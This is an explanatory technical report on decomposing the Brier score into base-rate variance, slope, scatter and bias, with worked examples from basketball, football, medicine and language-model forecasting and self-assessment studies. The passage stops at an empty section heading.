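# Decomposing the Brier score to diagnose AI forecasts and self-assessments

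## What the Brier score measures

The Brier score measures how accurate a set of probabilities was. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Meteorologists first used the score on rain forecasts. Researchers now use it to grade the probabilities that AI systems give to events in the world and to their own success at a task.

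The Brier score is an average, so it cannot show why a forecaster did badly. A model can get the same score because it has little information about the questions, because its probabilities are consistently too high, or because they vary for reasons unrelated to the answers. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) separates these faults by splitting the score into parts.

### Scoring a probability

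A binary question has two possible answers, Yes and No, and a rule for settling which one is right. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used questions such as whether the March 2026 report would show US consumer prices up at least 4.0% over the year. The forecaster states a probability p, between 0 and 1, that the answer will be Yes. The outcome index o is 1 if the answer turns out to be Yes and 0 if it is No. The Brier score for that question is (p − o)², and the score for a set of questions is the mean of these squares.

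Here is an invented forecaster with four questions.

| Question | Probability of Yes (p) | Outcome index (o) | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut its rate in March? | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Will the budget bill pass before the recess? | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Will oil close above $100 this month? | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Will the finance minister resign by June? | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The squares add up to 0.50, and dividing by four gives a Brier score of 0.125. The budget bill alone accounts for 72% of the total because squaring makes a miss of 0.6 count 36 times as much as a miss of 0.1.

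Older papers sometimes give Brier scores twice as large. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Glenn W. Brier (1950) added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so the original score ran from 0 to 2. Yes/No questions are now usually scored from 0 to 1.

### Why honest reporting pays

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that forecasters could not game. Under some grading schemes of the time, a forecaster could get a better score by forecasting something other than what he expected.

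Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and considers stating some number p. With probability q the event happens and the cost is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it does not happen and the cost is p². The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster's report doesn't affect the first term on the right. The second term is the squared difference between the stated and believed probabilities, which is zero only when p = q. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper when only the honest report has the best expected score, and they regard propriety as essential for evaluating forecasts.

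Some natural alternatives fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and o, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so exaggerating would lower the expected penalty. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%, treats 55% and 95% as the same answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure on binary questions.

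Properness concerns only the expected score, so it doesn't guarantee that honest probabilities give the best chance of winning a contest. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who, before a close election, picks one winner and answers every related question as if that result were certain. This forecaster does very badly half the time, but is more likely to finish first than one who reports honest probabilities. The squared penalty also ignores whether a forecast is too high or too low. *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) compares forecasts of 0% and 25% for an event with a true probability of 10%. The 0% forecast has the better expected score, 0.10 against 0.1125, although many people would rather hear 25% than be told that the event cannot happen.

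### Two forecasters who ignore the questions

Interpreting a Brier score requires a baseline. The simplest is a forecaster who says 50% every time. Whatever happens, the forecast is off by 0.5, so the score is always 0.5² = 0.25.

A better comparison is a forecaster who always states the base rate d, the share of questions in the set that resolved Yes. This forecaster's squared error is (1 − d)² on the questions that resolved Yes and d² on the rest, so the average is d(1 − d). In the four-question example, d is 0.25 and the average is 0.1875, so the invented forecaster's 0.125 beats both comparisons. Yates shows that stating any other constant c adds (c − d)² to the score, so the base rate is the best constant forecast.

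Meteorologists have called this constant forecast the "no skill" forecast. Yates thought the name slightly unfair, because choosing the right constant takes knowledge. A banker, for example, has a fair idea of how often personal loans default, but most other people do not. The base rate that researchers use as a benchmark is even stronger than an informed estimate, because they calculate it after the answers are known.

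The base-rate forecast is surprisingly hard to beat. In 1982 Yates reported on 38 students and faculty members who had forecast 20 college basketball games. Home teams won 65% of the games, so giving the home team a 65% chance every time would have scored 0.2275. Only nine of the 38 people did better than that, and fifteen did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

Language models can also score below 0.25 and still do worse than the base-rate forecaster. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the text of questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On events after the Claude models' training data ended, the base-rate forecaster scored about 0.216. Four Claude models from before the current generation scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, worse than if it had given the base rate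 for every question. Since d(1 − d) changes with the set of questions, raw scores from different sets are hard to compare.

### Calibration and discrimination

A good Brier score requires both calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen. Discrimination is the ability to assign different probabilities to events that will happen and events that won't.

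Yates illustrated the difference with two market analysts who only ever give a stock a 20% or 70% chance of rising. Analyst A is perfectly calibrated, because stocks rise 20% of the time when A says 20% and 70% of the time when A says 70%. When Analyst B says 20%, the stock always rises, and when B says 70%, it never does. B's probabilities are badly wrong, but they separate the rises from the falls perfectly. Yates would hire B. An investor who knows B's record can buy at every 20% and sell at every 70%.

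A has the better Brier score, however, on the numbers as stated. If we assume that each analyst uses the two figures equally often, A scores 0.185 and B scores 0.565, far worse than saying 50% every time. But replacing B's 20% with 100% and 70% with 0% would bring B's score down to 0. No such relabelling helps A, whose numbers already match the frequencies. This is why Yates considered discrimination the more fundamental skill and complained that psychologists wrote almost exclusively about calibration.

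The case for B depends on a long and stable track record. An investor new to B who took the figures at face value would be wrong on every trade. People who know nothing about a forecaster can use calibrated numbers immediately, which matters a good deal when the forecaster is a new AI model.

Perfectly calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated by construction but has no discrimination. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals and one question about each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred becomes pope. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but is plainly more useful. The second forecaster also has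 the better Brier score, though only slightly, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 (lower is better).

### What AI papers report

This report covers two kinds of probabilities that AI systems produce. The first kind, already described, is forecasts of world events, for which the outcome index records what happened. The second is self-assessments, a model's probabilities that its own answer is right or that it will complete a task, for which the outcome index is 1 if the model succeeds. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python coding tasks and separately had them attempt the tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026), which covers tasks in a command-line terminal, showed each model only the task instruction, averaged five of its estimates, and scored the average against repeated attempts.

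The same arithmetic applies to forecasts and self-assessments, but the results mean slightly different things. Yates considered people who answered factual questions, such as whether the Suez Canal is longer than the Panama Canal, and then stated how sure they were. For them, perfect discrimination would mean knowing exactly which of their answers were wrong, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that without knowing the right answers.

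Many papers on either kind of output give no breakdown of the Brier score and report one or both of two other figures.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration, and lower is better. Researchers sort the probabilities into bins, often ten, and calculate the absolute difference in each bin between the average probability and the share of events that happened. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Because the differences are absolute, ECE cannot show whether a model's probabilities were too high or too low.

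AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC), measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Yates's Analyst B would get 0, because B gave every event that happened a lower probability than every event that did not.

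AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so any adjustment that keeps the order leaves AUC unchanged. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) used Platt scaling, which passes a model's probabilities through a single fitted curve. Calibration improved a great deal, but discrimination did not change because the curve preserves the order.

### Equal scores, different faults

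Three hypothetical forecasters answer a long list of questions, half of which resolve Yes. The first says 50% every time. The second says 90% for every event that happens and 70% for every event that does not. The third says only 0% or 100%, and is right three times in four, both for events that happen and for events that do not.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
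| 90% if it happens, 70% if not | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Only 0% or 100%, right 75% of the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The three forecasters have identical scores but need different improvements. The first needs better information about the questions, and adjusting its probabilities can't substitute for that. The second already separates the two outcomes perfectly, so changing its two probabilities to 100% and 0% would reduce its score to 0. The third is overconfident, and replacing its forecasts of 0% and 100% with 25% and 75% would lower its score to 0.1875. Any further reduction would require better information.

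The same pattern appears in real forecasts, though the differences are smaller. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to forecast news events, changing only the scoring rule used as the reward. On 965 new questions, the copy trained on the logarithmic score had a Brier score of 0.1653, and the copy trained on the Brier score had 0.1648. The log-trained copy was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.043 against 0.057, and the Brier-trained copy ranked events slightly better, with an AUC of 0.751 against 0.741. The main comparison used one training run per reward, so the sizes of these gaps are somewhat uncertain.

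ECE and AUC help to tell such models apart, but they are on different scales and do not add up to the Brier score. They therefore can't be used to work out how much of the 0.165 came from forecasts that were too high on average, from failing to separate the events that happened from those that didn't, or from variation unrelated to the outcomes. Yates's covariance decomposition splits the score into parts that sum to it exactly. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) puts this decomposition in a new form.

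## The covariance decomposition, step by step

For any set of numbers, the mean of the squares equals the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) plus the square of the mean. Yates applied this rule to the errors, p − o, whose mean square is the Brier score:

Brier = variance of (p − o) + (mean of p − o)²

The forecaster's bias is the mean error, which equals the average probability minus the base rate d. The invented forecaster from the previous section gave probabilities of 70%, 60%, 20% and 10% to four questions, and only the first resolved Yes. The average probability was 0.40 and the base rate was 0.25, so the bias was 0.15 and its square was 0.0225.

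The variance of a difference equals the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. Covariance is the average product of two quantities' distances from their means, and here it is positive when higher probabilities go with Yes. The variance of the outcomes is d(1 − d), the score of someone who always states the base rate. Writing V for it gives the basic form of the decomposition:

Brier = V + variance of forecasts + bias² − 2 × covariance

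For the four questions this is 0.1875 + 0.0650 + 0.0225 − 0.1500 = 0.1250, the same score as before.

### From covariance to slope and scatter

A covariance of 0.075 is hard to interpret, but there is a simpler way to write it. Let p₁ be the mean probability on questions that resolved Yes and p₀ the mean on those that resolved No. The slope s is p₁ − p₀. The covariance is the average of p × o minus the product of the two averages. Since o is 0 on every No question, the average of p × o is d × p₁, and the overall mean probability is dp₁ + (1 − d)p₀. Therefore

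covariance = dp₁ − d[dp₁ + (1 − d)p₀] = d(1 − d)(p₁ − p₀) = sV

In the example p₁ is 0.7, p₀ is 0.3 and s is 0.4, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.1875 = 0.075.

The variance of the forecasts also has two sources. One is the distance between the two group means. The Yes mean lies (1 − d)s above the overall mean and the No mean lies ds below it, so the variance between the groups is

d(1 − d)²s² + (1 − d)d²s² = s²V

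The rest, called the scatter, is the average of the variances within each group, weighted by the group's share of the questions. In the example the scatter is 0.035, and all of it comes from the No questions, which got forecasts of 60%, 20% and 10%. Yates calls s²V the minimum forecast variance because a forecaster with slope s cannot have less. To reach that minimum, the forecaster would have to give the same probability to every event that happens and another probability to every event that does not.

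These substitutions give Yates's fuller form:

Brier = V + scatter + s²V + bias² − 2sV

Three of the terms contain V, and V − 2sV + s²V is V(1 − s)². The compact form is

**Brier = V(1 − s)² + scatter + bias²**

In the example, the three terms add up to 0.0675 + 0.0350 + 0.0225 = 0.1250. Imperfect separation of Yes from No accounts for 54% of the score, scatter for 28% and bias for 18%. No term can be negative, and all three are zero only when every event that happens gets 100% and every other event gets 0%.

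The compact form also separates the three forecasters from the previous section who all scored 0.25 on questions with a base rate of 50%.

| Forecaster | Slope | V(1 − s)² | Scatter | Bias² | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.2500 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% if it happens, 70% if not | 0.2 | 0.1600 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.25 |
| Only 0% or 100%, right 75% of the time | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.25 |

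### Three basketball forecasters

Yates illustrated the decomposition with three of the 38 people who forecast college basketball games. The three had the best score, the score one place better than the median, and the worst score. The event was a home-team win, which happened in 13 of the 20 games, so V was 0.2275 for everyone. The table gives his figures in the compact form.

| Forecaster | Slope | V(1 − s)² | Scatter | Bias² | Sum | Published score |
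|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.280 | 0.1179 | 0.0328 | 0.0254 | 0.1761 | 0.1762 |
| Near the median | 0.026 | 0.2158 | 0.0052 | 0.0225 | 0.2435 | 0.2434 |
| Worst | −0.075 | 0.2629 | 0.0918 | 0.0138 | 0.3685 | 0.3686 |

The sums differ from the published scores only in the last digit, because the inputs are rounded.

The article misstates one number in the fuller form. It gives the best forecaster's minimum variance as 0.0506, which would make the terms sum to 0.2089 instead of 0.1762. The correct value is 0.280² × 0.2275 = 0.0178. The wrong figure appears to be the total forecast variance, which is the minimum variance plus the scatter (0.0178 + 0.0328 = 0.0506).

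All three people underrated the home teams, by 12 to 16 percentage points on average. The worst forecaster had the smallest bias, so bias does not explain the ranking. The best forecaster ranked first because of slope, giving home teams a probability 28 points higher in games they won than in games they lost. The worst forecaster gave home teams about 51% when they won and 58% when they lost.

Yates concluded that the differences in covariance mattered most. That is true of the gap between the best forecaster and the one near the median, who had much less scatter but almost no slope. It is less true at the bottom of the ranking, where scatter accounts for 0.087 of the 0.125 difference between the worst score and the one near the median. The worst forecaster's negative slope may well have been due to chance, since there were only 20 games. Seven of the 38 people had negative slopes, none significantly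 different from zero.

### How much scatter calibration requires

Yates suggested interpreting scatter as a forecaster's response to things unrelated to the event. On this interpretation, less scatter is always better, and the best basketball forecaster had a lot of it to remove.

But a forecaster can have scatter without responding to anything irrelevant. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 80% to ten questions. Two of them will typically resolve No, and those two 80% forecasts add scatter to the No group, which also contains forecasts of 10% and 20%.

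The exact amount follows from the definition of calibration. Among the questions given a probability p, a share p resolve Yes, so the average of p × o equals the average of p². The mean forecast also equals the base rate. The covariance is then the average of p² minus the square of the mean forecast, which is the variance of the forecasts. Since the covariance is sV, a calibrated forecaster has

variance of forecasts = sV

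scatter = sV − s²V = s(1 − s)V

Brier = V(1 − s)² + s(1 − s)V = V(1 − s)

A calibrated forecaster can therefore have zero scatter only by knowing nothing (s = 0) or everything (s = 1).

Medical statisticians know the same relation from disease prediction. So and Sham (2010), in *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants*, calculated the risks that a correct genetic model would assign. When a disease affected 10% of people and the known variants explained 20% of the variance in underlying susceptibility, the predicted risks had a variance of 0.0072, which is 8% of V. The average predicted risk was 17.2% for people who got the disease and 9.2% for those who did not, so the slope was also 8 percentage points. Pencina, Fine and D'Agostino (2016), in *Discrimination slope and integrated discrimination improvement*, show that a simple recalibration makes the slope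 equal to a rescaled Brier score, which is equivalent to Brier = V(1 − s).

A useful benchmark for scatter is s(1 − s)V. If scatter is higher than this, the forecaster's probabilities vary more than their information justifies, because of overconfidence or noise. A forecaster with lower scatter is hedging by keeping their probabilities too close together.

By this standard, the best basketball forecaster was hedging, because the actual scatter was 0.0328, below the benchmark of 0.0459 for a slope of 0.280. The worst forecaster has no such benchmark, because their slope was negative and a calibrated forecaster's slope cannot be.

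By this benchmark, the average variance of the whole group's forecasts was too high by a factor of roughly two. It was 0.0379 across the 38 people, whereas a calibrated forecaster with the group's average slope of 0.074 would have a variance, sV, of about 0.017. Yates compared the 0.0379 with the average minimum variance, 0.0037, and took the result as a sign of tremendous scatter, 10 to 11 times the variability that their slopes made necessary. But even a calibrated forecaster's variance is 1/s times the minimum of s²V, or 13.5 times the minimum at a slope of 0.074.

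The older reading still appears in software manuals. The *brier* command in the statistics package Stata reports the scatter as "excess forecast variance". Its manual describes any variation above the minimum as useless, and warns that more than about 0.01 to 0.02 may mean a forecaster is attempting too much. The manual's example is a basketball pundit with a scatter of 0.0285. The pundit's slope was 0.259 and V was again 0.2275, so calibration would have required a scatter of 0.0437, and on these figures the pundit attempted too little.

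The manual reasons that a forecaster could have given p₁ to every eventual win and p₀ to every eventual loss without doing any worse. That is true, but only someone who already knew the results could do it, and that person should have said 100% and 0%. (The manual's formula section also prints the expression for the scatter under the name of the minimum variance, although the program's output is correct.)

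Football forecasts give a cleaner test because there are more of them. Foulley (2021), in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, applied several decompositions to a statistical model's forecasts of 384 Champions League matches. For away wins, the scatter was 0.0336, or 16% of V, which Foulley described as "noise". He also found these forecasts very well calibrated. The two findings are consistent because, at a slope of 0.205, the benchmark for scatter under perfect calibration is 0.0352. The model had slightly less than this, so there is no sign of excess noise.

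Low scatter can even be a warning sign. *The Covariance Decomposition of the Probability Score and Its Use* (1995) split the score into bias, slope and scatter to compare prognoses by physicians, their patients and the people who made decisions on the patients' behalf. The patients had low scatter because they put most of their estimates in the most optimistic category. The physicians were the best forecasters overall, despite being too pessimistic.

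### Four forecasters who score 0.175

The components are most useful when several forecasters have the same score for different reasons. Take a long list of questions with a base rate of 50%, so that V is 0.25. A calibrated forecaster says either 18.4% or 81.6%, equally often. The slope is 0.4, the scatter is 0.06 and the score is 0.15. Now suppose that three other forecasters have exactly the same information but report it badly:

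- The overconfident forecaster moves every probability away from 50%, multiplying the distance by 1.5.
- The hedging forecaster halves every distance from 50%.
- The biased forecaster adds 15.8 percentage points to every probability.

One more forecaster is perfectly calibrated but knows less, and says 22.6% or 77.4%. All four score 0.175.

| Forecaster | Probabilities | Slope | V(1 − s)² | Scatter | Benchmark s(1 − s)V | Bias² | Brier |
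|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 2.6% or 97.4% | 0.6 | 0.0400 | 0.1350 | 0.0600 | 0 | 0.175 |
| Hedging | 34.2% or 65.8% | 0.2 | 0.1600 | 0.0150 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.175 |
| Biased | 34.2% or 97.4% | 0.4 | 0.0900 | 0.0600 | 0.0600 | 0.0250 | 0.175 |
| Less informed | 22.6% or 77.4% | 0.3 | 0.1225 | 0.0525 | 0.0525 | 0 | 0.175 |

The Yates components show what is wrong with each of the overconfident, hedging and biased forecasters, which the usual summary figures would not distinguish. All three have an expected calibration error of 0.158, because every stated probability is 15.8 percentage points from the observed frequency. They also have the same AUC, 0.816, because none of the adjustments changes the order of the probabilities.

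They also show how much a simple correction can achieve. A linear recalibration multiplies every probability by a constant k and then adds another constant. This multiplies the slope by k and the scatter by k², and the added constant can bring the bias to zero. The score becomes V(1 − ks)² + k² × scatter, which is lowest when

k = sV / (s²V + scatter)

This k is the calibration slope, which comes from regressing outcomes on probabilities. The slope s comes from the reverse regression, of probabilities on outcomes. When the scatter equals s(1 − s)V, k is exactly 1 and the spread needs no adjustment. With more scatter, k is below 1 and the forecaster should pull the probabilities together, while with less scatter, k is above 1 and the forecaster should spread them out.

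With the best k and no bias, the score is

V × scatter / (scatter + s²V)

This gives 0.15 for the overconfident, hedging and biased forecasters, the same score as the calibrated forecaster they started from. For the less informed forecaster it gives 0.175, so recalibration does not improve its score.

The same formula gives 0.147 for the best basketball forecaster, compared with an actual score of 0.176. Most of the improvement would come from removing the bias, and only about 0.003 from spreading the forecasts 26% wider. These are best cases because the correction is fitted to the same 20 games used to score it. A correction fitted to old questions will usually help less on new ones, and stretched probabilities can end up below 0 or above 1.

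A slope can be misleading on its own. The overconfident forecaster has the same information as the hedging forecaster but three times the slope. *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers* warns about this problem in medicine, where researchers judge a new test by how much it raises a prediction model's slope, and poorly calibrated models can look better on that measure. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* describes the difference between two models' slopes as equal to the difference between their Brier scores divided by V. This is true when both models are calibrated, because Brier = V(1 − s) for each. It isn't true of the overconfident and hedging forecasters, whose slopes differ by 0.4 even though their Brier scores are equal.

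Excess scatter is also ambiguous, because it can come from overconfidence or from random noise. The overconfident forecaster has a slope of 0.6 and a scatter of 0.135, but a better-informed forecaster could have the same figures. If a calibrated forecaster with a slope of 0.6 added random noise with a variance of 0.075, the scatter would rise from 0.06 to 0.135 and the score from 0.10 to 0.175. Pulling the probabilities closer together would bring either forecaster's score to 0.15. Averaging many independent answers to each question could bring the noisy forecaster's score close to 0.10, but it wouldn't help someone who is overconfident in the same way every time.

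Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model of the forecasts to try to separate information from noise, and found that similar improvements in the Brier score came from different sources. Their components add up to the statistical model's estimate of the improvement over the untrained language model, and this estimate differed slightly from the improvement they observed.

The table below collects the patterns. Real forecasters often have more than one fault, so the rows can apply in combination.

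| Symptom | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias well above or below zero | Probabilities too high or too low across the board | Subtract the bias from every probability |
| Scatter well above s(1 − s)V | Overconfidence, or noise unrelated to the outcomes | Pull probabilities towards the base rate; if repeated answers differ, average them |
| Scatter well below s(1 − s)V | Hedging | Spread probabilities away from the base rate |
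| Little bias, scatter close to s(1 − s)V, small slope | Too little information, or poor use of it | Better evidence or reasoning; linear recalibration will not help |
| Negative slope | Reading the evidence backwards, or chance in a small sample | Check on new questions before reversing anything |

### Recovering scatter from published figures

Few papers report scatter, but it is often possible to calculate it. The necessary figures are the Brier score, the base rate, and the mean probability for each outcome:

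scatter = Brier − d(1 − p₁)² − (1 − d)p₀²

The formula follows from treating Yes and No questions separately. On the Yes questions the average error is p₁ − 1, and on the No questions it is p₀. If the forecaster had given every question its group's mean probability, the score would have been d(1 − p₁)² + (1 − d)p₀². The rest of the actual score comes from variation within the groups. Vieira includes this split in a review of older decompositions, where the two parts are called "correctness" and "excess". The first part equals V(1 − s)² + bias², so it can also be calculated when a paper reports the slope and the bias instead of the group means.

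Foulley published both the inputs and the scatter, which makes it possible to test the recipe. Away teams won 121 of the 384 matches, so d is 0.3151. The model gave them an average of 44.84% when they won and 24.30% when they did not, and its Brier score was 0.1700. The calculation is

0.1700 − 0.3151 × 0.5516² − 0.6849 × 0.2430² = 0.1700 − 0.0959 − 0.0404 = 0.0337

Foulley's own figure is 0.0336.

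For home wins, the recipe gives a scatter of 0.0445 instead of the published 0.0413 because the paper misprints one of the two means. It lists them as 63.08% and 37.88% but gives their difference as 24.20 points, so the higher mean should be 62.08%. With that correction, the recipe gives 0.0413.

An error of one point in one mean moved the estimated scatter by about 8%. If a paper rounds both means to whole percentages, the scatter for a case like this could be off by almost 0.004 in either direction. The Brier score must also be on the scale from 0 to 1 (Brier's original version needs halving), and every figure must cover the same questions with the same weights. A variance cannot be negative, so a negative result means something is wrong with the inputs.

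If a paper reports only one group's mean probability, the reader can calculate the other from the overall mean, which is dp₁ + (1 − d)p₀. A Brier score and an AUC are not enough to find the missing mean, because many combinations of slope and scatter are compatible with the same order of probabilities.

### How the parts relate to Murphy's

Many AI papers that break down the Brier score use a different decomposition, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. Murphy's decomposition groups questions by forecast probability, while Yates's groups them by outcome.

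*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation. Suppose a forecaster uses a limited number of probabilities. A share w of the questions gets the probability p, and a fraction q of those questions resolves Yes. The average squared error on them is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Averaging q(1 − q) over all the groups gives V minus the variance of q. The total is therefore

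Brier = V + reliability − resolution

where reliability is the weighted average of (p − q)² and resolution is the weighted average of (q − d)². Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much the frequency of Yes differs from group to group, so higher is better. It is also the variance the forecasts would have if the forecaster replaced every stated probability with the frequency that actually followed it.

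The two decompositions are equal to the same score, which ties their parts together. Yates expressed the link as

reliability = variance of forecasts + bias² − 2 × covariance + resolution

He took this to show that reliability and resolution are not independent of each other, as some psychologists had assumed.

The overconfident, hedging and biased forecasters described above each have a reliability of 0.025 and a resolution of 0.1, while the less informed forecaster has a reliability of 0 and a resolution of 0.075. Murphy's terms therefore show that the first three are miscalibrated and the fourth is not, but they do not show which kind of miscalibration each of the three has.

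Yates raised this problem about an experiment in which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff trained people to judge how likely their answers to factual questions were to be right. Reliability generally improved, while resolution stayed about the same. Murphy's terms could not show what had changed in the participants' judgments. Yates pointed out that they might only have shifted all their probabilities up or down, which he considered uninteresting. He would have been impressed if they had instead reduced the variance of their judgments or strengthened the connection with the outcomes.

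Murphy's terms do reveal one fault that Yates's miss. Suppose a forecaster says 20%, 50% and 80% equally often, and the events happen 30%, 30% and 90% of the time. The bias is zero, the slope is 0.24, and the scatter is 0.0456, exactly the benchmark for that slope. By the Yates components this forecaster looks perfectly calibrated, yet all three probabilities are wrong. The errors cancel in a straight-line fit, so no linear recalibration can improve the score of 0.19. Replacing each probability with its observed frequency would reduce the score to 0.17, and Murphy's reliability term equals this potential gain of 0.02. Pencina and colleagues make the general point that correcting the average and the calibration slope does not remove every form of miscalibration.

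Reliability has three sources: the squared bias, a spread that is too wide or too narrow, and any remaining bend in the relation between probabilities and frequencies. The Yates components determine the first two, since the squared bias is itself a component and the error from the wrong spread is (1 − k)² times the variance of the forecasts. For the overconfident forecaster, k is 2/3 and the variance is 0.225, so the wrong spread accounts for the full reliability term of 0.025. Only Murphy's method, or a plot of frequencies against probabilities, can reveal the bend.

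Yates's components have the practical advantage of being computed directly from the raw probabilities. Murphy's method needs several questions at each probability, so researchers usually sort forecasts into bins first. The choice of bins can then change the values of the terms.

Murphy's terms can only partly be converted into those of the covariance decomposition. When a paper reports all of Murphy's terms, as Li and colleagues' does for Claude Opus, readers can obtain V and reliability minus resolution. That difference equals scatter + bias² − s(2 − s)V, but one number isn't enough to determine the scatter, the bias and the slope s. Readers also need the mean probability for each outcome to calculate the slope and scatter.

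### Vieira's rearrangement

The variance of the forecasts enters the basic form of the decomposition with a plus sign, but a forecaster should not simply make it as small as possible. Bringing it to zero requires giving the same probability every time, which also brings the covariance to zero and leaves the forecaster with no skill. Yates therefore advised forecasters to minimise the variance of their forecasts subject to making full use of their ability to tell events apart.

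Vieira removes the need for this qualification by arranging the same terms differently. Writing σₚ for the standard deviation of the probabilities (the square root of their variance) and σₒ for that of the outcomes, so that σₒ² = V, the new form is

Brier = (σₚ − σₒ)² + 2(σₚσₒ − covariance) + bias²

Multiplying out the first two terms gives back the original form. The first term is the variance mismatch, which is zero when the probabilities vary as much as the outcomes. The second is the covariance deficit. It can't be negative, because the covariance of two quantities never exceeds the product of their standard deviations, and it is zero only when probabilities and outcomes are perfectly correlated. None of the three terms can be negative, so a perfect score requires all three to be zero. A perfect forecaster's probabilities therefore have the same variance as the outcomes, rather than the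 smallest possible variance.

This describes a perfect forecaster, but it is poor advice for one with imperfect information. If that forecaster is calibrated, their probabilities have variance sV, so they should vary less than the outcomes do. The calibrated forecaster who says 18.4% or 81.6% has a variance mismatch of 0.034 and a covariance deficit of 0.116, which add up to 0.15. The overconfident forecaster has a mismatch of only 0.001, but a deficit of 0.174 and a worse score. Matching the variance of the outcomes would mean saying only 0% or 100%, and would raise the score to 0.184.

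Vieira's three terms, as shares of the total, match a split that textbooks on economic forecasting attribute to Henri Theil. The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients* recounts that Clive Granger and Paul Newbold objected to this split in 1973 because there is no reason to expect even an optimal forecast to vary as much as the thing it predicts. They preferred another of Theil's splits, which separates the error into three parts: bias, a component that a linear correction can remove, and a remainder that it cannot.

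The choice of decomposition can change the diagnosis. In one of The Economics Network's examples, a series alternates between −1 and 1 and the forecast is 0 in every period but the last. The variance mismatch accounts for 96% of the squared error, which seems to imply that the forecasts should vary much more. But the split that Granger and Newbold preferred shows that a linear correction could remove only 9% of the error.

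## Outcome-index variance and the choice of questions

The variance of the outcomes, V, is the one term in the decomposition that a forecaster cannot influence. It is 0 when every question has the same answer and has a maximum of 0.25 when half the questions resolve Yes. A forecaster who moves to a different set of questions can therefore get a much better or worse Brier score with no change in skill.

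### Two diagnosticians

Yates imagined two diagnosticians who estimate the chance that each of their patients has a disease. Diagnostician A scores 0.13 and Diagnostician B scores 0.23, so A seems much better. But 10% of A's patients have the disease, compared with 45% of B's.

| Diagnostician | Brier | Base rate | V | Brier − V | 1 − Brier/V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.13 | 10% | 0.0900 | +0.0400 | −44% |
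| B | 0.23 | 45% | 0.2475 | −0.0175 | +7% |

Subtracting V reverses the ranking. A would have scored better by giving every patient a 10% chance, while B beat the equivalent constant forecast of 45%.

Real forecasts can show an even larger effect. In *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a language model read Australian electricity market notices and fed the results to a statistical model, which estimated the chance of a price spike in the next 24 hours. The system's Brier score was 0.102 on data from 2022 to 2024 and 0.017 on data from August to October 2026. The score improved sixfold as the base rate of spikes fell from 14.0% to 1.56%, but the system went from beating the base-rate forecast by 15% to doing 11% worse than it.

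The score still depends on V after V is subtracted. A calibrated forecaster's score is V(1 − s), so the difference from V is −sV. With a slope s of 0.3, this difference would be −0.027 on A's patients and −0.074 on B's. Dividing by V instead gives the Brier skill score, 1 − Brier/V, which equals s for any calibrated forecaster, whatever the value of V. The skill score is unstable when events are very rare, because V is close to zero and small errors can change the result a lot.

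Studies that compare two periods, such as Li and colleagues' Polymarket study, need the same check. The check also matters for self-assessments, where the base rate is the model's own accuracy and so differs between models that attempt the same tasks.

V depends only on how often the answer is Yes, so it does not measure how predictable the answers are. A hundred coin flips and a hundred questions with obvious answers can both have a V of 0.25. Forecasters who choose their own questions can therefore benefit by choosing easy ones. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017) point out in *An IRT forecasting model* that a person's average Brier score depends on which events they choose to forecast.

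### How mixing topics creates slope

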